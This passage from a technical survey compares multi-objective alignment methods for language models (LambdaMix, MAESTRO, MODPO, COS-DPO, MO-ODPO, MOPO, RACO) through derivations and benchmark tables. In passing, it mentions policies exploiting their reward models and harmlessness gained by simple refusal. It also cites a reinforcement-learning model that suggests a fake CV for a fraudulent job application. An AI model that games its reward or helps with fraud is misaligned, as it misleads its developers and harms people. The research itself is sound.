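Karouzos and Aletras compared their own method, LambdaMix, with Preference Vector and a version of hierarchical experts. LambdaMix jointly trains one adapter per objective. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it had a higher hypervolume than Preference Vector on all four models tested. It also beat plain averaging and several merging rules that drop or reconcile conflicting parameter changes.

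Hierarchical experts did better, reaching a helpfulness score of 5.44 on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the highest of LambdaMix's rivals. But one LambdaMix setting scored 5.50 and also exceeded every rival on harmlessness. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, hierarchical experts had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix. The version of hierarchical experts tested used two specialists, their merged model and a router, so it needed three training stages.

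### Merging or joint training

Merging takes less compute than a separate training run for every set of preference weights, but a jointly trained policy may need only one run. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the jointly trained MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as long as either rewarded soups or Bone Soups. MAESTRO clearly beat Bone Soups in hypervolume on the two assistant tasks, but its lead on summaries was well within the variation between training runs.

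They also measured how well each method serves the user it serves worst, by taking the lowest weighted total over eleven sets of weights:

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded soups | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |

Joint training helps the worst-served user considerably on the two assistant tasks but not at all on summaries. Its advantage probably arises because it trains the model on the intermediate balances, whereas merging produces them with a formula not optimised for the task.

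The evidence has an obvious bias, since the developers of jointly trained models ran both 2026 comparisons. Karouzos and Aletras also left out Bone Soups, the stronger of the two merging methods that Lee and colleagues tested. But crowdworkers also preferred the results of joint training in a 2023 study by Jang and colleagues, who were proposing merging. Joint training therefore looks like the better choice for a fixed list of objectives, whether with these methods or earlier ones such as Conditional Language Policy (2024).

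Merging is more attractive when the list of objectives keeps changing, or when suitable specialists already exist. Different teams can train specialists at the same time without sharing their data, if they all start from the same model. Rame and colleagues see this as a way to build personalised models from private datasets.

Some of the improvements reduce this flexibility. In Bone Soups, every specialist's reward includes a share of every objective. Adding humour to a system for helpfulness and harmlessness would therefore change the rewards of both existing specialists, and a developer following the published method would have to train all three from the start. With Rewarded soups, the developer would have to train only the humour specialist, but the resulting Pareto front would be worse.

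## Multi-objective preference optimization from comparisons

Most specialist models used for merging are trained with reinforcement learning, which is slow and needs a reward model for every objective. DPO trains on comparisons directly, but a comparison only records which of two responses somebody preferred, so trade-off weights have no obvious place in its loss. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds these weights to the DPO loss in a method called multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). MODPO learns one objective from comparisons and takes the scores on the others from reward models.

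### Deriving the loss

For two objectives, the policy π that maximises w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, minus the usual penalty for drifting, satisfies

w₁r₁(x,y) + w₂r₂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Suppose annotators have compared responses on the first objective only, and a reward model supplies r₂. Solving for r₁ gives

r₁(x,y) = (1/w₁) · [β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − w₂r₂(x,y) + β log Z(x)]

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotators' choice between two responses depends only on the difference in r₁, so the term with Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. Write y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one, and D for how much training has raised the first relative to the second:

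D = log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

Making the recorded choices as probable as possible then means minimising

−log σ( (1/w₁) · [βD − w₂(r₂(x,y⁺) − r₂(x,y⁻))] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The term with r₂ is the margin. With w₁ = 1 it vanishes and the formula is ordinary DPO, while further objectives just add their own weighted score differences to it. In code, the change takes two extra lines.

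### One pair at equal weights

If annotators found y⁺ more helpful than y⁻, but y⁺ scores two points lower on harmlessness, then with both weights at 0.5 the expression inside σ is 2βD + 2. At the start of training D is zero, so the annotators' choice already has a modelled probability of 88%. Raising D therefore lowers the loss only about a quarter as fast as it would if the two answers were equally harmless, which makes the push towards y⁺ weaker.

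| Harmlessness of the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one | Two points lower | Equal | Two points higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial probability of the annotators' choice | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Push towards the preferred answer (equal case = 1) | 0.24 | 1 | 1.76 |

Even with the margin, a single comparison always pushes the policy towards the answer the annotator chose. Whether the policy ends up favouring y⁺ depends on how often annotators choose y⁻ instead. If 88% prefer y⁺, its helpfulness advantage is two points, which offsets its harmlessness deficit, and the policy should keep its original odds between the two answers. This is because each label for y⁻ pushes with a strength of 1.76 and each label for y⁺ with a strength of 0.24, so the 12% of labels for y⁻ balance the 88% for y⁺. If only 73% prefer y⁺, the policy moves towards y⁻. Most datasets have one label per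 pair, so in practice this balance has to come from many similar pairs.

### What MODPO saves, and what it doesn't

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 7-billion-parameter models. Training one model on BeaverTails took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. For long answers to factual questions, it took 9.4 hours, compared with 34.0. When they relabeled the BeaverTails comparisons with two public reward models, so that the true rewards were known, MODPO's front was at least as good as reinforcement learning's. MODPO did better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. They suspect that harmlessness is easy to achieve with reinforcement learning because the model only has to refuse to reply. On the factual questions, MODPO did better for every pair of objectives, though the models that graded the answers were also used in training.

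A model trained with DPO can take the place of a separately trained scorer. In the BeaverTails experiments, Zhou and colleagues first trained a model for harmlessness with DPO, then used the log of the ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's as r₂. They also used this model as the policy for users who put all the weight on harmlessness.

However, the weights are constants in the loss, so each new set of weights needs its own training run. Six settings at 4 hours each take 24 hours instead of 83, but they still produce six separate models rather than one steerable policy.

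Dividing by w₁ also causes trouble when w₁ is close to zero. At w₁ = 0.05, a two-point difference on the second objective becomes a margin of 38. The comparison then has either practically no effect or an effect 20 times stronger than β alone would give, depending on which answer scores higher on that objective. In *COS-DPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found MODPO's training unstable when a weight was close to zero and left MODPO out of their main language-model comparison. They thought the instability might be partly due to a clash between MODPO and their own way of adapting the model.

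### Putting the weights into the model's input

Ren and colleagues avoid separate training runs by making the weights part of the model's input. Their method, earlier called HyperDPO, draws new random weights at each training step, gives them to the model, and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses, one per objective. After training, the user supplies the weights.

A language model's input consists of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. COS-DPO places eight artificial tokens in front of the prompt. Two small networks turn the trade-off weights into a mask that scales the numbers in these tokens, so any weights can be given to the model without writing them as text. The rest of the architecture stays the same.

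The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators compared the same pairs of responses on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Each method produced 11 settings.

| Method | Hypervolume | Training time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate DPO run for each set of weights | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| Averaged DPO specialists | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

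One run therefore matched eleven, but the two axes of this front are the model's errors in predicting held-out comparisons, and nobody scored the text it wrote. A model can correctly rank answers it is given and still write poor ones, so this result is better evidence that conditioning works as an optimisation technique than that users would notice the difference.

COS-DPO also lets users control how far the model departs from its starting point. Ren and colleagues prove that multiplying β by c is equivalent to mixing the original model's scores and the trained model's scores in proportions 1 − 1/c and 1/c. With c = 2, for example, the result lies halfway between them. They demonstrated this control on a model that ranks web pages.

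### Ranking the model's own responses

Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), which Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, developed mostly at Google, also trains one model for all weights, but creates its own comparisons. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw random weights, round them to one decimal place, and write them in front of the prompt, as in "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
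2. Have the current model write two responses.
3. Score both on every objective with reward models that see the original prompt without the weights.
4. Label the response with the higher weighted total as preferred, and make an ordinary DPO update.

Suppose one response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.7. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the first wins 0.70 to 0.54. With 20%, it loses 0.40 to 0.66. The same two responses get opposite labels when the weights in the prompt change, which trains the model to use the weights. The label records only which response wins, so at equal weights the second response's narrow lead of 0.60 to 0.55 counts as much as a large one.

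Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on HH-RLHF (Anthropic-HH in their paper) and on Reddit TL;DR, where the model summarises posts. They used two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 and gave all methods roughly equal training compute. With both models on both datasets, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a model trained by reinforcement learning with the weights in its prompt.

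It did not dominate averaged specialists trained with online DPO. These reached the highest score on each single objective, so a specialist would be better for someone who cares about only one quality. They also had a very wide front, but gave worse compromises between the objectives.

Gupta and colleagues plotted these fronts using the same rewards they had used in training, so they also had a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses from each method at 80/20 and 20/80 weights. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than its rivals', with the smallest lead over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning. In one example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. At 80% helpfulness, the reinforcement-learning model suggests a fake CV, while MO-ODPO's model advises against the plan and lists the risks. At 20%, both refuse. MO-ODPO gives the more sensible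 answer at 80%, but its answer changes less between the two settings, so the example is weak evidence for steerability.

### Sensitivity to the sampled weights

The choice of training weights matters a great deal. Gupta and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly the weight tends to be split between objectives. With two objectives and α = 1, every split is equally likely, and 60% of draws put between 20% and 80% of the weight on the first objective. This share rises to 96% with α = 5 and drops to 41% with α = 0.5, because most draws then put a large majority of the weight on one objective.

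On HH-RLHF, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On Reddit TL;DR, a high α produced summaries clustered around a single point of the Pareto front, whatever trade-off the user asked for. The best α was 1.0 on HH-RLHF and 0.7 on Reddit TL;DR.

A plausible explanation is that training near the ends teaches a model little about compromise, while training near the centre does little to teach it to distinguish between prompts. That doesn't explain why each dataset suffers mainly from one of the two problems. Gupta and colleagues say that choosing a suitable α easily avoids both, but finding one requires training and comparing several models, which takes away part of the saving from a single run.

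Lee and colleagues found the same sensitivity in 2026 with reinforcement learning, so online DPO isn't the cause. Setting α = 5 was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness, and α = 0.5 restored it. They argue that the hardest weights also shift as the policy improves, so no fixed α can suit all of training. Their method therefore adjusts the distribution during training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst.

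### When two objectives rank a pair oppositely

If one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, a weighted sum of DPO losses, as in COS-DPO, contains two terms that pull in opposite directions. The total is lowest when

σ(βD) = w₁

where D now measures the shift towards the more helpful response and w₁ is the weight on helpfulness. At equal weights the pulls cancel and the pair teaches the model nothing. With β = 1 and a reference model that finds both responses equally likely, 60% of the weight on helpfulness gives the helpful response a probability of 60%. With β = 0.1, the value Ren and colleagues used, the same weight gives it 98%.

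These labels don't show how much a difference matters. A slightly less clear explanation and a dangerous instruction each count as one lost comparison. With many annotators, the difference would show up in how often they prefer each response, but a weighted sum of losses averages those frequencies, whereas MODPO averages the underlying rewards. Suppose a response is four points better on helpfulness, so that 98% of annotators prefer it on that objective, and one point worse on harmlessness, where 27% prefer it. With equal weights, β = 1 and even starting odds in both cases, averaging rewards gives the response a probability of 82%, while averaging losses gives it 63%. Averaging losses thus greatly reduces the influence of strong preferences, which may be one reason Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO consistently beat weighted DPO losses in their relabelled experiments.

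*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran et al., 2025) tested discarding the pairs on which objectives disagree. On an artificial problem with a known Pareto front, the resulting policy missed large parts of the front because the discarded pairs were the only ones that contained information about the trade-off.

### Minimum levels instead of weights

Agnihotri and colleagues also doubt that users can make sense of weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even mean. Their method, MOPO, picks one primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others:

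maximise P(win on the primary objective) − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

subject to P(win on each other objective) ≥ its minimum

A "win" means annotators prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy. The parameter τ plays the role of β. MOPO estimates win probabilities from comparisons and does not need reward models.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often. The first wins 80% of comparisons on helpfulness and 30% on harmlessness, and the second wins 40% and 90%. If helpfulness is the primary objective and harmlessness must reach 60%, the best policy (with τ = 1) gives each answer half the time, because the average of 30% and 90% is exactly 60%.

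To find such a policy, MOPO gives each secondary objective a multiplier λ and raises it while that objective is below its minimum. For a fixed λ, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that grows with

exp((helpfulness win rate + λ · harmlessness win rate)/τ)

In the example, λ settles at 2/3, which corresponds to weights of 60% on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness. MOPO thus still uses a weighted sum, but of win probabilities, and it finds the weights for the user. This makes the request easier to understand but adds few reachable policies.

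MOPO enforces the minimum only on average, so a minimum on harmlessness does not guarantee that each answer is safe. In the example, the model half the time gives the answer that loses 70% of its harmlessness comparisons. In the artificial problem, Agnihotri and colleagues motivate the method with a rule that applies the minimum to every answer, a much stronger condition than the one MOPO enforces.

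Win rates estimated from a limited dataset can also be too optimistic. MOPO therefore replaces each secondary win rate with a pessimistic estimate. It computes this estimate by shifting weight towards the data where that objective does worst, while staying within a fixed KL distance of the reference model. It then trains the final policy to imitate the reference model's responses, giving more weight to those the solution favours.

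The paper reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way dominated the baselines. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the method again and repeats this result. The model is small, so it is unclear whether MOPO works as well for current assistants. Agnihotri and colleagues aim for a single policy conditioned on preferences, but the optimisation problem takes the minimums as given, so as stated it has to be solved again for each new set of minimums.

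### Correcting conflicting updates

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps one DPO loss per objective and changes how training combines them. Each loss has a gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Averaging the gradients can improve one objective at another's expense even when some direction would improve both.

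For example, suppose a model has two parameters and its two losses have gradients g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their equal-weight average is g₀ = (1, 0.5). A small step against g₀ reduces the first loss at a rate of 3 but increases the second at a rate of 0.5. RACO adds a correction to g₀, with length c times that of g₀, chosen to help the objective that would otherwise improve least. With c = 0.5, the combined direction is about (0.61, 0.90), and a small step against it reduces the first loss at a rate of 1.8 and the second at a rate of 0.3.

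When users put most of the weight on one objective, this correction can favour the other too much. Chen and colleagues therefore cap each objective's share of the correction at its trade-off weight. With weights of 90% and 10%, for example, the cap changes shares of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.1, so the correction now favours the first objective. However, the published algorithm then rescales the correction to its full length, so the cap has no effect if the uncapped correction relies entirely on the second objective.

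The correction also cannot resolve a direct conflict, where two objectives favour opposite responses in the same pair. Their gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, so no step improves both objectives. At the start of training, with unequal weights and c = 0.5, RACO only halves the step towards the objective with more weight. Its advantage must come from other examples, where some change to the parameters can improve both objectives.

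Chen and colleagues prove that training can converge only to critical points of the ordinary weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. RACO may take a better path, or reach a better critical point when there are several, but it still targets the weighted sum of losses, so it has the same problem with strong and weak preferences. They report that RACO achieves better trade-offs than existing methods on summaries and safety across Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, a more current and varied set than in the other experiments here. As in MODPO, the weights are fixed during a training run, so each balance needs its own model.

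### The data each method needs

| Method | Preference data used directly | Reward models | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MODPO | Comparisons on one objective | One for each other objective | One per set of weights |
| COS-DPO | Comparisons on every objective | None | One |
| MO-ODPO | None, only prompts | One for each objective | One |
| MOPO | Comparisons on every objective | None | One per set of minimums |
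| RACO | Comparisons on every objective | None | One per set of weights |

MO-ODPO seems to need the least data, but its reward models must first be trained, usually on comparisons. Its practical advantage is that the comparisons for different objectives can come from unrelated datasets. Gupta and colleagues point out that most preference data cover one objective at a time, and that labelling the same responses on several is laborious. A reward model can score any response, so it can supply the missing scores. It can also score the current model's responses rather than those an older model wrote when the data were collected. However, MO-ODPO has to generate responses throughout training, and the policy may learn to exploit the reward models.

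MODPO is a reasonable choice for a developer who needs two or three fixed trade-offs and already has scorers for all but one objective. Only COS-DPO and MO-ODPO offer continuous control without repeated training, and of these two, only MO-ODPO has published results on the quality of the generated text.

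## Training one policy across the whole range of trade-offs

A jointly trained policy receives many different trade-off weights w, usually drawn at random, during a single training run. Most methods of this kind use reinforcement learning. These methods score each response with the weighted total for the w the model received, and make responses with high totals more likely under that w. MO-ODPO instead uses the weights to rank pairs of responses.

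The quantity to maximise is the usual penalised reward, averaged over the weights as well as the prompts:

average over w of [Σ wᵢJᵢ(w) − β · KL(policy given w ‖ reference model)]

Here Jᵢ(w) is the average score on objective i when the policy receives w. If a network could hold a separate policy for every w, it wouldn't matter how often each w came up in training, as long as every one did. A real network uses mostly the same parameters for every request, so a change that helps one user can make responses worse for another. The results therefore depend on how w enters the network and on which values of w the developer samples during training.

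### Weights in the prompt or in the parameters

The simplest option is to write the preference weights into the prompt. Another is to have them change the network's parameters directly. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on T5, a family of small Google models. Its parameter version keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each objective and shares the rest between requests. Given weights w, it uses the weighted average Σ wᵢθᵢ of the copies θᵢ. Rewarded soups uses the same formula, but Conditional Language Policy trains the copies together on different mixes of weights.

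A toy example shows why joint training can help. Suppose a question has three possible answers, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two objectives. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, one specialist always gives the first answer and the other always gives the second. The third answer is best when the objectives are weighted equally, but neither specialist learns it because another answer scores higher on its own objective. When Wang and colleagues ran this example, joint training found the third answer and rewarded soups did not.

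They then trained a 220-million-parameter model to summarise news articles. One reward measured factual consistency and favoured short summaries, while two others favoured longer ones. Both jointly trained versions mostly dominated rewarded soups, but the prompt version covered a much narrower range of trade-offs. The parameter version responded to the weights after 10,000 training steps, while the prompt version needed about 60,000. Copying only the attention layers, which relate words in a text to one another, worked nearly as well as copying everything and used a fifth of the extra memory. Copying only the final layer worked badly. With three rewards, specialists still did best for users who put all the weight on one reward.

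The prompt version's results also depended on model size, collapsing to a single point with 60 million parameters but spreading out much better with 770 million. Its weakness may therefore partly disappear in larger models. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the 770-million-parameter models' summaries of 2,000 articles, judging conciseness at one setting and quality at another. The attention version's win rate was 16.5% higher than the prompt version's and 9.5% higher than that of rewarded soups.

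Panacea also puts the weights into the parameters. For each large matrix W₀ in the original model, it uses

W = W₀ + Σⱼ σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ + s · Σᵢ wᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ

The first sum is a learned correction that applies to all users. The second contains one correction per objective, scaled by that objective's weight. Each term is the product of a column and a row of numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that the learned σ values were typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than most trade-off weights, so the method also learns a scaling factor s for each matrix. They report better fronts than their baselines on problems with up to ten objectives.

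Panacea has done poorly in later tests by other researchers. When Karouzos and Aletras reimplemented it on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, changing the preference weights moved average helpfulness by only 0.16 points. Its hypervolume was 0.691, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.685.

Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method of *One Model for All* (2026), puts the weights in the prompt. According to Karouzos and Aletras, it also explicitly constrains how the rewards correspond to the requested weights. In their tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with MOC had a hypervolume of 0.527, below the untrained model's 0.620. They had replaced part of MOC's training algorithm to match their own, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

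### LambdaMix

Karouzos and Aletras designed LambdaMix around one low-rank adapter per objective. For a request w, each adapted matrix becomes

W(w) = W₀ + c · Σ wₜBₜAₜ

where BₜAₜ is the adapter for objective t and c is a constant, 16 in the experiments. Every Bₜ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model for every w.

Because the weights sum to one, this formula has the same form as the parameter version of Wang and colleagues' method, but with low-rank corrections instead of full copies. The paper tests only the prompt version of their method, so it doesn't show how LambdaMix compares with the parameter version, the most similar method.

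Training uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those with above-average scores more likely. LambdaMix first standardises each objective's scores within the group, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has three responses, and the user puts 40% of the weight on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness:

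| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total from raw scores | Total from standardised scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Third | 20 | 0 | 8 | −0.2 |

The most helpful response has the highest raw total only because the helpfulness scores are larger numbers. With standardised totals, the most harmless response scores highest, as the user asked. LambdaMix then standardises the totals again over the whole batch of 64 responses.

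The drawback is that small differences count as much as large ones. If the harmlessness scores had been 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the last column would be the same. A weight of 60% therefore no longer fixes how much of one reward makes up for a given loss in the other.

LambdaMix also schedules the training weights, rotating through four target pairs: all the weight on the first objective, all on the second, an even split, and one random draw. Every pair starts at an even split and moves towards its target. By the formula in the paper, the two extreme pairs have about 98% of the weight on one objective by the 30th of 500 updates. From then on, three quarters of the updates use either a nearly pure objective or an exact even split, so the behaviour at a setting such as 70/30 must come largely from mixing adapters that learned at other settings.

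### Hypervolume without control

The table shows results on helpfulness and harmlessness for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The three controls have the same two adapters as LambdaMix. One varies only the mixture of adapters during training, one varies only the reward weights, and one keeps both at an even split. All three could use the same eleven mixtures in the test.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
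| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Only the mixture varies | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the reward weights vary | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Both fixed | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Untrained model | 0.685 | 0 | 0 |

The control with both fixed hardly responds to the user and never trained on different balances, yet it achieves nearly half of LambdaMix's lead in hypervolume over the prompt version. The second adapter, which doubles the number of trainable parameters, may explain some of this. At equal weights, LambdaMix also beat a single-adapter specialist trained for exactly that balance on the same number of responses, by 5.59 to 5.04 on helpfulness and 8.49 to 7.75 on harmlessness.

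The spans are better evidence for joint training, because they are large only when the mixture and the reward weights vary together. A short calculation suggests why. Each adapter's update is proportional in size to its share of the mixture. If all balances are equally common, the first update gives helpfulness twice as much influence as harmlessness on the helpfulness adapter, and half as much on the harmlessness adapter. In all three controls, the two objectives have equal influence on each adapter, so the adapters learn much the same thing and changing the mixture does little.

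The same pattern held on mathematics problems with added instructions about format and length. LambdaMix could shift accuracy by 29 percentage points and had a hypervolume of 0.810, compared with 3 points and 0.522 for the prompt version.

On Olmo 3, hierarchical experts reached a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix, with 0.784 against 0.763 on helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.558 against 0.529 on mathematics. Hierarchical experts used three times as many training responses. Prompting did worse than both, with 0.440 on helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.404 on mathematics.

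Separate standardisation helped on helpfulness and harmlessness for all four models, but on mathematics for only two. It hurt on the task of rewriting comments for privacy, where it lowered LambdaMix's hypervolume on Qwen3.5 from 0.438 to 0.386, below the 0.419 of plainly averaged specialists.

Good average control can still give a particular user a bad answer, as with the marketing question that Karouzos and Aletras asked:

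| Weight on helpfulness | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Declines and offers ethical strategies | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | Explains scarcity tactics and warns against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | Explains price anchoring, with an ethical caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The answer at full helpfulness dominates the one at equal weights. A user who wanted an even balance got the answer with the lowest equal-weight total of the three.

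All of these experiments use two objectives, and extending the method to more is future work. The formula works for any number of adapters, but more objectives can be balanced in far more ways, and a schedule with four pairs of weights would have to change.

### MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues also put the weights in the prompt, but chose them differently during training. Their method, MAESTRO, starts each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. It trains the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction. MAESTRO uses a separate prediction for each objective.

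As with MO-ODPO, no single Dirichlet distribution of weights suited every pair of objectives. This may be because the weight at which the preferred response changes differs between pairs. If one response is a point more helpful and another is nine points funnier, the helpful one is preferred only when helpfulness has more than 90% of the weight. That happens in about one draw in a thousand with α = 5, compared with one in ten with α = 1 and one in five with α = 0.5. With α = 5, the helpful response would almost never be preferred during training, so the model could ignore the weights and lose almost nothing. If the two advantages were equal, the preference would change at 50%, and draws near the centre would include both outcomes.

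Averaging over w also lets training sacrifice rare weights. If a change to the model adds a point for 90% of the draws and removes a point for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.8, so training accepts it. Lee and colleagues therefore maximise the result under the least favourable distribution in a set of Dirichlet distributions. An "adversary", a small procedure inside the training loop, looks for that distribution:

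1. Draw weights for eight prompts from the current distribution and have the model respond.
2. Compare each response with the other seven on every objective, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and combine these scores using the weights. Rewards with large numerical ranges therefore don't dominate.
3. Update each Dirichlet parameter by αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−ηgᵢ), where η is a step size.
4. Draw new weights for 64 prompts from the updated distribution and train the policy on them.

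In the third step, gᵢ is the average of (R − R̄) · (log wᵢ − its expected value), where R is a response's combined score and R̄ is the batch average. If responses at balanced weights score below average, both parameters rise and more later draws fall near the centre. Limits on αᵢ keep the draws spread out, because picking only the worst w would cause abrupt jumps between settings.

On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO matched or beat three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. The improvement was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness but substantial for humour and helpfulness. Its front also matched or exceeded the front from eleven separate runs, one per setting, and took less than a tenth of the training time. With three objectives, MAESTRO covered a wider region than the merging methods and Rewards-in-Context.

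A policy trained on one pair of objectives also responded to the other pair when only the opening text changed. Its scores covered four to five times the range that the starting model reached with the same prompts. LambdaMix cannot transfer in this way, because its adapters are specific to particular objectives.

The way the adversary identifies badly served weights is questionable. It favors weights with low totals, but totals are often lower in the middle of a front even when the policy is as good as possible. If the available policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), for example, the best weighted total is 10 at either end and only 6 at equal weights. Lee and colleagues observed much higher totals at the ends on BeaverTails and concluded that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts in the interior. However, it would also concentrate there if the policy could not improve any further.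 The distance from the best achievable total would be a better target, but measuring it requires the separate runs that the method is meant to avoid.

When the objectives barely conflict, the adversary can't create a trade-off between them. When faithfulness was paired with a different model of summary quality, MAESTRO collapsed to a single point, and even separate training runs spread out only slightly.

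### Interference between objectives

Raising a weighted total can lower one of its parts. For a fixed w, the formula for the best penalised policy implies how each average score changes at the start of training. The change in objective i is proportional to the covariance between its score and the weighted total, taken over the policy's responses to a prompt:

Cov(rᵢ, Σ wⱼrⱼ) = wᵢVar(rᵢ) + Σ wⱼCov(rᵢ, rⱼ), with the last sum over the other objectives

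Covariance is positive when two scores tend to be high for the same responses and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. An objective's own weight therefore helps raise its score, but the score falls if the other objectives have enough weight and favour different responses.

Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.66 between harmlessness and helpfulness on responses to BeaverTails prompts. If, for example, the ordinary correlation were −0.65 and the standard deviations were 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, then at equal weights the covariance with the weighted sum would be 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15 for helpfulness and 2 − 0.65 = 1.35 for harmlessness. Training on that sum would lower helpfulness at first, even though helpfulness has half the weight.

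If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance is 0.175 for each and both rise. In this calculation, neither of two standardised objectives with equal weights can fall, because a correlation can't be lower than −1. This may be one reason separate standardisation helped LambdaMix on harmlessness and helpfulness. With three objectives, one can fall. If brevity has a correlation of −0.65 with both helpfulness and detail, its covariance at equal weights is (1 − 0.65 − 0.65)/3 = −0.1, and responses get longer.

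A jointly trained policy has a further problem, because an update for one w also changes its behaviour at others. Lee and colleagues split the average update for objective m into two parts:

average of wₘgₘ(w) = μₘ · average of gₘ(w) + Cov(wₘ, gₘ(w))

Here gₘ(w) is the direction in parameter space that raises objective m when the policy receives w, and μₘ is the average weight on that objective. If the policy ignores w, gₘ(w) is the same for every w, so the covariance is zero and training only pushes the policy towards the average balance. The covariance indicates how the policy's behaviour should change with w.

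This explains a difference between the two ways of supplying the weights. With one adapter per objective, the covariance is present from the first update at which the weights vary, because w scales each adapter's update. When the weights are written in the prompt, the covariance depends on whether the network already reacts to those numbers. This may be why Wang and colleagues' prompt version took so much longer to respond.

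Incomplete conditioning also makes the penalty for drifting too strong. With two rewards, a policy that ignored w would receive half of each on average, while a specialist would receive all of one. β would have to be half as large to match the specialist's balance between reward and penalty. Lowering β in this way improved MAESTRO's fronts, which suggests that its conditioning was still incomplete. But the policy could also drift further in total in those runs, so the smaller β may not account for the whole improvement.

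### Whether prompts are enough

Karouzos and Aletras found that stating the weights in the prompt gave weak control, while Lee and colleagues got their best results with it. Neither paper tested the other's method, and they trained their prompt versions quite differently:

| | Prompt version in the LambdaMix paper | MAESTRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Three Qwen models and Olmo 3, 4 to 27 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
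| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO |
| Adapter rank | 8 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Use of each response | One update | Four passes |
| Text that states the weights | Names of objectives and numbers, after the prompt | Percentages and descriptions, before the prompt |

Most of these differences favour MAESTRO. Its adapters have eight times the rank and its learning rate is ten times higher, though the two papers scale their adapters differently, so the steps are not directly comparable. The descriptions also help, since the model covered less of the range at the extremes when Lee and colleagues removed them. In the other paper, the text given to the model contained only labels such as "pku_helpfulness".

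The choice of training weights may matter even more. MAESTRO draws new weights for each of about 30,000 prompts, while LambdaMix uses one pair for a whole update and mostly reuses the same three pairs. If the prompt version followed LambdaMix's schedule, which the paper doesn't specify, it had little training in how to respond to a weight such as 0.3. Adapters are less affected because the formula interpolates between the settings used in training. The schedules also run in opposite directions. LambdaMix starts at an even split and moves towards the extremes, while MAESTRO starts with all balances equally likely and then concentrates on those with low totals.

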